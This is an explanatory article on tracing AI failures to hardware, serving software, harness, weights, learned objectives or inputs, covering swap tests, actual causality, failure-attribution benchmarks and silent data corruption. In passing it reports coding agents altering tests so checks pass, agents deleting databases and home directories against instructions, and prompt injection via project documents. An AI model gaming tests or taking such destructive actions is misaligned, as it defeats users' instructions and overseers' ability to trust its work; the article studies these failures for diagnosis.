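# Attributing AI failures to hardware, weights, learned objectives or inputs

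## What can go wrong in an AI system, and where

Failure attribution means tracing an AI system's misbehaviour to its cause. The systems are mostly large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, and agents, which connect a language model to tools like a command line or a web browser so that it can act as well as answer. When an agent wipes a database or a chatbot gives a wrong answer, people usually attribute the failure to one of four things: the hardware that does the arithmetic, the weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how a neural network turns input into output), an objective the model has learned, or the input it received.

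Who has to repair what depends on where the failure lies. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, complains that public debate fails to distinguish bad information from bad systems. One of his cases is a sepsis-prediction model from the company Epic Systems, which missed roughly two-thirds of the sepsis cases at the US hospital group Michigan Medicine. Santoro blames the hospital's records, in which key laboratory values were late, missing or in fields that the model could not parse. If he is right, the hospital should fix its record-keeping, and retraining the model would do little good. But a model that fails whenever staff enter values late arguably has a weakness of its own. Running the same model on complete records would help show whether the records caused the missed cases.

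### Failures, faults and standards

Engineers distinguish between failures and faults. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure as "an incident that occurs when the delivered service deviates from the correct service", and a fault as its root cause. The distinction is older than modern AI, and the standard account of it is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault can remain in a system for months without causing a failure, because nothing has activated it or because another part of the system compensates for it.

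The definition depends on the word "correct", but an AI system usually has to meet several standards at once: what its developer intended, what a published specification requires, and what the user asked for. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic instructed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. If the rule had no such exception and a user asked for a 400-word explanation of a small change, a 400-word reply would do what the user requested but break the developer's rule. Inspecting the chips or weights could not settle whether that reply was a failure, because the answer depends on which standard is applied.

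A developer can also hold conflicting standards. Anthropic withdrew the real word-limit instruction after four days because one evaluation had shown a 3% drop in performance. A reply could keep to the limit and still contain worse code than the company wanted. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) even counts as a failure the Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre, although it does what its makers intended. That use of the word is defensible, but it leaves no fault to find in the system. An investigator therefore has to state the standard before looking for a fault.

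### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to delete the temporary files in a project but keep notes.txt. The message goes first to the harness, the program around the model that assembles its prompt, keeps its history and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before adding the user's message, that harness collects standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, then the assistant's own earlier messages. All of this is input to the model, and the user's sentence may be a small part of it.

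Software called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures that users of open-source models reported, found that wrong output, as opposed to a crash, was a distinctive sign of a tokenizer defect.

The network then uses its weights to turn the list of integers, by multiplying and adding, into a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Code separate from the weights picks one token based on these probabilities. This code is part of the serving software, which runs the weights on chips and includes the compiler and the routing of requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company picks at random from the most probable tokens, keeping only enough of them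 for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

To see the effect of that threshold, suppose the model has written the start of a delete command, and its candidates for the next token are "build" at 0.90, "tmp" at 0.07, "logs" at 0.02 and "notes" at 0.006, with the remaining 0.004 spread over all other tokens. At a threshold of 0.99, the first three candidates are enough to reach it, so "notes" drops out. With the same weights and a threshold of 0.999, "notes" stays in, and about six runs in a thousand will wrongly name it.

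Chips do the arithmetic at every step, usually with several working together. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so even sorting the probabilities requires the chips to exchange data. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, until the model has produced a reply or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history grows too long for the model, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter substitute, which engineers call compaction.

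The usual list of four causes omits the serving software and the harness, both of which can cause failures. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem traced weeks of degraded answers to faults in routing, configuration and a compiler, and its 2026 update traced another period of degraded answers to changes in the harness and the prompt. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 57,780 development records (bug reports, code changes, release notes) from 30 open-source agents and classed 45.3% of them as related to the harness. That figure measures where developers spend their effort, not how often harness faults cause failures, since people who maintain an agent can edit its harness but mostly cannot edit the model.

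### What training sets, and what a model learns

A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It starts with more or less random weights and a large body of text. At each position in the text, it takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty called the loss, commonly −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next batch of text. Later stages often replace the loss with a reward, such as a point for each piece of code that passes its tests, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

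The loss or reward is the training objective. It is a formula in the developer's code, and anyone with access can read it. Yu and colleagues list a badly chosen loss function among the faults of AI models, next to poor training data and unsuitable network designs. (Santoro warns that "data" can mean either the material for training or what the system reads in use. Training data does its work through the weights, and only what the system reads in use is input.)

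A learned objective is an aim that people ascribe to a trained model because it predicts the model's behaviour across many situations. If a model is rewarded for passing tests, the aims "write code that works" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward wherever the tests are thorough, so the training objective alone does not determine which aim will describe the finished model. The two aims lead to different behaviour when editing a test is easier than fixing the program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of coding agents that altered the checks in a test and left the faulty program as it was. Such reports are consistent with the aim of passing tests, but also with a muddled instruction or a single bad guess, and some researchers doubt that talk of aims describes anything real in a model.

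Learned objectives differ from the other possible causes of an AI failure because an engineer cannot investigate them separately with a swap test, which means replacing one thing and seeing whether the failure goes away. The engineer can run the same weights on different chips, load different weights onto the same chips, give the same model a different input, or change the serving software or the harness. But a learned objective describes what the weights do across many inputs, so the engineer cannot replace it without changing the weights.

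### How surveys divide the system

Researchers who catalogue AI failures usually divide the system into layers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 160 papers and code repositories under six headings. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) uses eleven layers, starting with the hardware and its power supply. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), written by employees of a vendor in the field, covers only gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several model providers. Chen and colleagues apply a seven-layer scheme to the harness.

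| Scheme | Layers | Place for a learned objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Service, model, framework, toolkit, platform, infrastructure | None |
| Lin and Zhang | Hardware, power, system software, AI frameworks, models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning, agentic AI | "Goal misalignment", in the top layer |
| Pandey and Singh | Network, streaming, session state, model behaviour, governance and cost | None |
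| Chen and colleagues | Execution environment, tools, context and memory, lifecycle, observability, verification, governance | None (harness only) |

Lin and Zhang are the exception in giving aims their own layer, six places above the layer for models. The stack is harmless as a checklist but misleading as a picture of the machine, because it suggests that a technician could service each layer separately. A technician can service a power supply that way, but a misaligned goal in layer 11 does not exist apart from the model in layer 5 and the model's current input.

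Pandey and Singh document five failures, all in the software surrounding the model, where an engineer can reproduce the bug with a short script. They also have a heading for model behaviour, but list nothing under it because they found no failure there that met the same standard of evidence. They separate loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones. In one silent failure, two processes serving the same conversation each saved their own version of the history, and the later save erased what the earlier one had added. Every request returned a success code, but the model was answering from a history with missing turns, so an observer who saw only the answers would have blamed the model.

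### A deleted file

In the earlier example, the user wants the temporary files gone and notes.txt kept, but the assistant deletes notes.txt as well. Incidents like this do happen, and some are much larger. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that erased a company's production database despite instructions against destructive commands. Each candidate leads to a different hypothesis about why the assistant deleted notes.txt.

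**Hardware.** A memory fault can flip bits in a stored weight, and the corrupted model may then write a fluent command with the wrong file name in it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) simulated such faults by flipping two bits in a single random weight in more than 4,300 agent runs. Most of the damage was obvious, such as malformed commands or one token repeated endlessly, but a few faults produced well-formed actions that were wrong. Repairing the system means taking the faulty memory out of service and reloading the weights from a clean copy. This failure involves both hardware and weights, because the fault begins in the hardware and acts through a changed weight.

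**Serving software.** The weights gave the right file name the highest probability, but a bug in the code that picks tokens discarded it. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token in this way. Engineers would fix or roll back the code without changing the weights.

A failure comes from the **weights** when training has left the model unreliable at a particular kind of command. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` but did not mark the character as literal text. The tilde is also shorthand for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory. The developer would train the model further on such cases.

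**Harness.** The session ran long, so the harness compacted the history and dropped the instruction "keep notes.txt". Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions lost this way, and point out that a better model alone cannot solve the problem. The remedy is a harness that keeps the user's constraints through every compaction or requires confirmation before any deletion.

**Input.** An old project document lists notes.txt as a temporary file, and the model acted on that. The fix is to correct the document. If an attacker planted the line, this is prompt injection, which appears in 21 of the reports, and the fix also includes limiting what the agent may do after it reads untrusted text.

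**Learned objective.** Under this hypothesis, training rewarded tidy folders, and the model now behaves as though a tidy folder were the aim, whatever the user has said about exceptions. The model should therefore also remove protected files in other projects, and under other wordings, whenever keeping them leaves the folder less tidy. The developer would have to change the reward and retrain, which would produce new weights. The fix is thus to the same component as under the weights hypothesis, but the two hypotheses differ in how widespread the failure should be and in what the new training should reward.

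A single incident can have more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues sorted 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found the model among the causes in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of proposed actions in 105. These counts total more than 290 because many reports had several causes. They don't reliably show how common each cause is in ordinary use, since people post the incidents that annoy or frighten them. The scheme also has no category for hardware or serving software, so a deletion that began with a flipped bit would probably have been classified as a mistake by the model.

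A case from July 2026 involves several of these possible causes. Users had complained that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was deleting files unexpectedly. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, gave an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Sottiaux said that most often the user had granted full access, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files a program can reach). The model tried to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that names the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory itself. The missing sandbox is attributable to the harness and to the user who switched it off, and the faulty command to the model. Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake", which is a claim about the model's aims. The facts about settings and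 commands do not establish that claim, because a model that aimed to clear the disk could have issued the same command as one that had confused two directories.

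## What it takes to show that one part caused the failure

In the GPT-5.6 deletions, a missing sandbox and a faulty command both contributed to the loss of the home directory. An investigator needs a testable definition of "cause" to say that either one caused it. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines a part of a system as a cause of a failure if changing that part, while holding the rest fixed, would change whether or how often the failure happens. A failure can have more than one cause under this definition. The missing sandbox and the faulty command both qualify, because a sandbox would have blocked the command and a correct command would have done no harm even without a sandbox.

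The change must also affect the outcome only through the part under test. If the failures stop after an engineer both moves a model to new chips and updates the compiler, either change could be the reason.

### The swap test

Swap tests put Woodward's definition into practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls them differential testing and advises engineers to rule out the evaluator and the execution environment before blaming the agent, since a broken test can make good work look like a failure.

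To test a chip, an engineer runs the same weights, software and input on another chip of the same model. A different type of chip would need its own compiled code, so the serving software would change along with the hardware. To test the serving software, the engineer rolls it back to an earlier version on the same machines. To test the weights, the engineer loads an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and runs it with the same prompt. This swap replaces everything training put into the weights at once, so the engineer cannot tell from it whether a missing skill or a learned objective caused the failure. Philosophers also dispute whether an aim can be a cause if the weights already determine the output (the problem of causal exclusion).

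Inputs are the easiest part to change precisely. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) that kept a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its apparent source, from the model's own reasoning to a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Because nothing else in the text differed, the change of source must have caused the increase.

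One run before the swap and one after are rarely enough, because the serving software picks tokens at random. If a system fails on 2% of runs and an engineer replaces an unrelated part, there is still about a 13% chance (0.98^100) that the next 100 runs will all succeed, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the new part fixed the failure. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineer needs about 1,140 runs before the swap and another 1,140 after it to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, but only about 26 before and 26 after to detect a rise from 2% to 30%. Always choosing the most probable token would remove most of the randomness, but it would also hide any failure that begins with a less probable token.

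Long agent runs are harder to hold fixed. To learn whether a mistake at step 40 led to a deletion at step 60, an engineer has to restore the files and running programs as they were at step 40, edit the history the agent sees, and let it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether such a restoration reproduces the original run, using a scripted agent with no language model, tools that failed at random, and 24 saved states. Five copies of each saved state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

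Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, so the test also needs an unedited control to compare with the original run. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because the final score was the same in every case and nobody has measured the effect on agents driven by a model. Editing the history can also create a situation that no real run would contain. For example, if the agent has already deleted the file, a history without the deletion no longer matches the disk.

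### When two changes act together

Developers often change several parts within a short time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's harness and prompt in 2026. Suppose a developer releases new weights together with a new prompt, and the share of runs in which the assistant deletes a protected file rises from 2% to 30%. Engineers then run all four combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
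| Old weights | 2% | 4% |
| New weights | 4% | 30% |

Each change alone raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If the effects added up, the two together would raise it to 6%, but the actual rate is 30%. The interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both changes are present, is therefore 30 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 24 points, out of a total increase of 28. Perhaps the new prompt adds a request for tidy folders, which the model mostly ignored with the old weights, and the new weights make it follow instructions more literally.

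The size of an interaction depends partly on how we expect independent changes to combine. Each change here doubles the failure rate, so we could also multiply the effects and expect 2% × 2 × 2 = 8%, which leaves 22 points unexplained. Whether we add or multiply matters little in this example, but if the combined rate had been 8%, the interaction would have been 2 points by addition and zero by multiplication.

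An engineer who installs the new weights first sees the failure rate rise from 2% to 4%, then to 30% after adding the new prompt, and so attributes 2 points to the weights and 26 to the prompt. A colleague who starts with the prompt measures just as correctly but attributes 26 points to the weights and 2 to the prompt. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, removes this dependence on order by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. Each change gets (2 + 26) / 2 = 14 points, and the shares add up to the total increase of 28.

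That equal split is a poor guide to repair. Reverting the prompt would lower the failure rate by 26 points, and so would reverting the weights. Very different situations can also produce the same split:

| How the changes combine | Neither | Weights only | Prompt only | Both | Interaction | Shapley share of each | Points removed by reverting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They need each other | 2% | 4% | 4% | 30% | +24 | 14 | 26 |
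| They add up | 2% | 16% | 16% | 30% | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Either is enough | 2% | 30% | 30% | 30% | −28 | 14 | 0 |

The Shapley value is reasonable for sharing responsibility between two teams or ranking a long list of changes to investigate, though calculating it exactly for ten changes can require 1,024 combinations. An engineer choosing a repair needs the four rates instead. In the original example, they show that undoing either change fixes nearly all the failures, so the engineer can undo whichever is easier. That will usually be the prompt, but the new weights will still be sensitive to any later prompt that asks for tidiness.

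### Causes of a single event

Failure rates describe many runs, but an investigator often has to explain a single event, such as the erasure of a database. Theories of actual causality deal with such cases. The simplest is the but-for test, which David Lewis proposed in 1973. Under this test, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first.

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard cases in which the but-for test goes wrong. In the first, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if one of them had not dropped a match, so by the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there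 first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so by the same test her throw did not cause the bottle to break.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) repaired the test by letting the investigator first set some other facts, within limits, and then ask whether the suspected cause makes a difference. If the investigator sets aside the second match, the forest burns only if the first is lit, so the first counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. (In a later version of the definition, Halpern counts each match as part of a joint cause.) For the bottle, the investigator holds fixed that Billy's rock never hit it, and the bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw.

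An AI failure can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose two old project documents list notes.txt as a temporary file, and either is enough to make the assistant delete it. If an engineer corrects only one of them, the assistant still deletes the file, so testing the documents one at a time makes it seem that neither caused the deletion. The engineer can detect this by correcting both at once, or by starting from a clean project and adding the documents back one at a time.

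Now suppose there is only one such document, and the assistant deletes notes.txt at step 12 because of it, but a clean-up script in the harness would have deleted the file at step 20 anyway. Correcting the document would not save the file. However, the log shows a deletion at step 12 and a script that later found nothing to delete. If we hold fixed that the script deleted nothing, the file would have survived without the document's error. The document therefore caused this loss and the script did not, though both need repair equally. One fault can hide another in practice too. Among Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs, a workaround for one fault hid another until engineers removed the workaround. If a failure persists after a part is swapped, the engineer should check whether it is still the same failure, with the same command at the same step, before ruling out that part.

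### Reproducing a crash and avoiding one

Elimelech and colleagues applied actual causality to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They looked for sufficient explanations of crashes, meaning sets of obstacles that reproduce the crash with no other obstacles on the track, and no longer do so if any one of them is removed. They added two rules. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car's sensor had detected, and the new crash must be of the same type as the original, which for the car meant hitting the same obstacle. Without the second rule, a run in which the car avoided the original crash and then hit something else would count as a reproduction.

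The study analysed 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, and the median size of the smallest explanation was two or three obstacles. On the tracks with 15 obstacles, finding a smallest explanation by trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulations. A faster method first estimated each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of obstacles that includes it and must be changed to alter the outcome. (Each arsonist would score ½.) When it used 200 simulations for these estimates, the faster method needed 399 in total and still found explanations of the smallest size. With six obstacles, the estimates took more simulations than they saved.

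A sufficient explanation does not tell an engineer how to prevent the crash. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore added necessary explanations: sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome, again with no obstacle to spare. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash into obstacle 6. Removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone could not have caused it. Obstacles 1 and 3 thus stand in for each other, as the two documents did. (Removing obstacle 6 would work too, but only because the car would have nothing to hit there.)

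The researchers tested the idea on 15 track designs in two simulators, with 100 crashes for each design. For each crash, they ran up to 400 simulations to find a similar scene in which the car would not fail in that way. In the simpler simulator, both their method and random search always succeeded. In the more realistic one, their method had the highest success rate of the three they compared. It also needed smaller changes to the scene in almost every setting, so knowing which obstacles mattered helped with the repair.

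Both studies rely on simulations in which the same scene always produces the same drive. A language model that samples its tokens at random can give different outputs for the same input, so an engineer has to run each combination many times and count the failure as reproduced if the model fails at a similar rate.

### Causes and faults

A swap test can implicate a part that isn't faulty. In the example of the assistant that deleted notes.txt because of an old document, correcting the document would prevent the failure. New weights might too, if the stronger model detected the conflict with the user's instruction and kept the file. The weights and the document are both causes, but which one is at fault depends on what each was supposed to do. If the specification requires the model to put the user's instructions above anything it reads in a file, the fault is in the weights. If the developer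 never promised that, and the user's team was responsible for keeping the document accurate, the fault is in the document.

People draw the same distinction outside computing. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but investigators usually blame the spark, because oxygen is supposed to be there. If the fire started in a sealed chamber that was supposed to contain no oxygen, they would blame the leak that let oxygen in.

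The car studies show how easily a list of causes can be mistaken for a list of faults. Their explanations list only obstacles, because the researchers varied the obstacles and kept the track and the controller the same. The obstacles caused the crash, but the controller was at fault, because its task was to reach the end of the track wherever the obstacles stood. The explanations are still useful because they identify the layouts that the controller cannot handle.

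### Is a root cause only a place to stop?

If every failure has many causes, and each of those has causes of its own, a "root cause" may just be the point where people stopped looking. The physician Richard Cook argued similarly in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several faults at once, so singling one out as the root is a mistake.

Research on AI agents gives the objection some support. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought caused the failure in 289 runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a correct run. If the agents started by writing code, an expert who expected them to search the web first would blame that step,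 while another who found it acceptable would not.

But some stopping points lead to better repairs than others. In the earlier case, compaction dropped the instruction to keep notes.txt. Restoring the file from a backup helps one user once, and repeating the instruction helps only until the next compaction. Changing the harness to preserve such instructions helps everyone who uses it, and engineers can measure the improvement by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. A rushed release schedule might be a cause further back, and a slower schedule might prevent many other failures, but this is much harder to check because nobody can run the same release with and without the rush.

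The best place to stop tracing causes also depends on who is asking. A user can keep backups, a harness developer can rewrite compaction, and a model developer can train the model to ask before it deletes anything. So the objection is right that failures seldom have one root cause for everybody, but that doesn't make the choice of where to stop arbitrary. Once an investigator has said which parts someone can change, it is a factual question which change would prevent the most failures for the money and effort it takes.

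### Finding the failing step automatically

Reading the log of a failed multi-agent run takes a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the benchmark Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if replacing the agent's mistaken action with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would make the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the answer, so each failure has a single label. But the earliest error may not be the best one to repair, because a check late in the run might catch it along with many other mistakes.

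Three expert annotators judged these counterfactuals by reading the logs, without re-running the systems. They spent about 84 hours and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The models did much worse. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it went through the log step by step. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

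Results have improved considerably since. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave newer models the same task. Who&When contains short runs from automatically generated systems, averaging 9 steps, and longer runs from a hand-built system, averaging 29. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on the long ones (Claude Opus 4.8). These percentages suggest that about 63 short runs and 28 long runs were tested, so a single long run changes the score by more than 3 points. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 50.0% and 32.8% with the much older GPT-4o by first having it trace how errors spread from one step to the next.

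Scores are far higher on benchmarks in which researchers plant the errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and word fragments in each step. The classifier found 88.5% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, a larger successor benchmark, but only 27.1% and 37.5% of the errors in two sets of natural failures. The set on which it scored 37.5% comes from *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), where the best entrant had reached 45.2%.

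| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short runs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, short runs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, long runs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
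| Zhao and colleagues, best entrant | Who&When, short runs | not scored | 45.2% |
| Duan and colleagues | Planted errors | 85.1% | 88.5% |

Planted errors seem to be easier to find partly because planting leaves traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a group of runs in Who&When Pro in which the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning, whatever its content, finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training scored below 60% but lost at most 9 points. The near-perfect scores therefore came largely from how the benchmark was made. The 88.5% may have a similar cause, since the classifier of Duan and colleagues did almost as well with the content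 words masked.

Natural failures can also be hard to trace when the source is several steps away. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well agents trace a bad result in a data pipeline to its source. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% when the source was one link away to 67% at three links, and weaker models tended to stop about one link short. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits what any score can mean. In and colleagues found that when language models were sampled several times, their range of answers matched the different experts' reasoning well. They blame the low scores on benchmarks that accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match an expert.

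A model's internal activations may also contain more information about the failing step than its written answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read these activations. For a small Qwen model, the probe identified the failing step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's written answers. But the probes were trained on labelled examples and the model wrote its answers without them, so some of the gap may come from the probes learning where annotators tend to place errors.

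All these methods analyze a finished log, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading a log cannot distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. They want an attribution to be based on repeated runs in which the suspected step was changed, or on a method checked against such runs. Automatic readers could still reduce that work. On the natural failures from CatchBench, the classifier's top three choices included the right step 77.8% of the time, so an engineer could start by re-running the agent from those three steps.

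## Hardware faults and faults in the software that runs the model

Re-running a suspected step gives a clear answer only if the chips and the serving software behave the same way each time, and often they don't. A defective chip, the clearest example of what Alan Turing called an error of functioning, can return wrong results. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, can produce wrong instructions for a working chip. A configuration error can cause correct code to run with the wrong settings or on the wrong server. Working chips can also round numbers differently from one run to the next, which is usually not a fault. Users see only the answers, so they tend to report all of these as the model getting worse.

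### What a flipped bit does

A chip stores each number as a row of bits, and the harm from a wrong bit depends mostly on its position. Much of the training of large models uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction F. The value is ±(1 + F/128) × 2^(E − 127).

The number 1.0 has E = 127 and F = 0. Changing its lowest fraction bit makes F = 1 and gives 1.0078125, an error of less than 1%. The number 0.5 has E = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. The top exponent bit counts for 128, so changing it from 0 to 1 makes E = 254 and gives 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

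| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Any of the seven fraction bits | 0.504 to 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Any of the next six exponent bits | 0.125 down to about 2.7 × 10^-20 |
| Top exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Only one of these sixteen flips does serious damage. A network computes most of its internal values by adding up thousands of products, so losing one term or increasing it by half barely changes the sum. But a term of 10^38 makes all the others negligible. The next multiplication can then exceed the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38, and produce infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), an error value that spreads because almost any calculation that uses it also returns NaN.

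Flipping an exponent bit enlarges a number if the bit was 0 and shrinks it if the bit was 1. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor as 2^(2^j) for bit j, counting from j = 0 at the low end. Very small numbers tend to have more zeros among their exponent bits, so flips are more likely to enlarge them. This matters for training because gradients, which the training program uses to calculate which way and how far to move each weight, are usually very small.

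A gradient of 2^-20, for example, has E = 107 (01101011), and flipping bit 4 multiplies it by 65,536. Xia and colleagues multiplied the loss by 2^15 before calculating the gradients, then divided them by 2^15 before updating the weights. The scaled gradient has E = 122 (01111010), so flipping bit 4 divides it by 65,536, which does little harm.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested each bit position separately. They trained a 60-million-weight model for 1,000 steps and flipped a chosen bit in the inputs to some of its matrix multiplications in about one step out of ten. Flips in the sign bit, the fraction bits and the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaNs.

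### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Memory usually has error-correcting codes that catch a flipped bit, but arithmetic circuits have much less protection.

Corruption is very rare on any one chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. (GPUs are the chips that most AI developers use.) It reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would have an incident about every 220 years on average, and a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every eight days. Thirteen of the incidents came in the first half of the period, before engineers had removed most of the bad chips. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training,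 such as a NaN in the loss.

When something does go visibly wrong, engineers usually suspect the code first. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and report that engineers often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist. In one case, engineers started training ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of the runs, not always at the same step. A bug in the code would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so they suspected the hardware.

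Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because many of them fail only on particular operations and ranges of numbers. A chip can also pass every test when new and fail later. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

### How a chip's fault becomes a fault in the weights

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how such chips affect a model in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with the order of every operation fixed. Healthy machines produced identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

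The researchers measured the effects of the faults at three levels. At the submodule level, they compared the outputs of a faulty machine and a healthy one for every attention block and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component that alternate in a language model. After each comparison, they overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's so that errors could not build up. Three of the faulty machines made no errors in this setting, while on the worst one about 2.9% of the values from the attention blocks were wrong.

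To study single training steps, they let errors build up within each step, then copied the healthy weights across at the end of it. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. They also studied a whole training period, during which they left the errors uncorrected.

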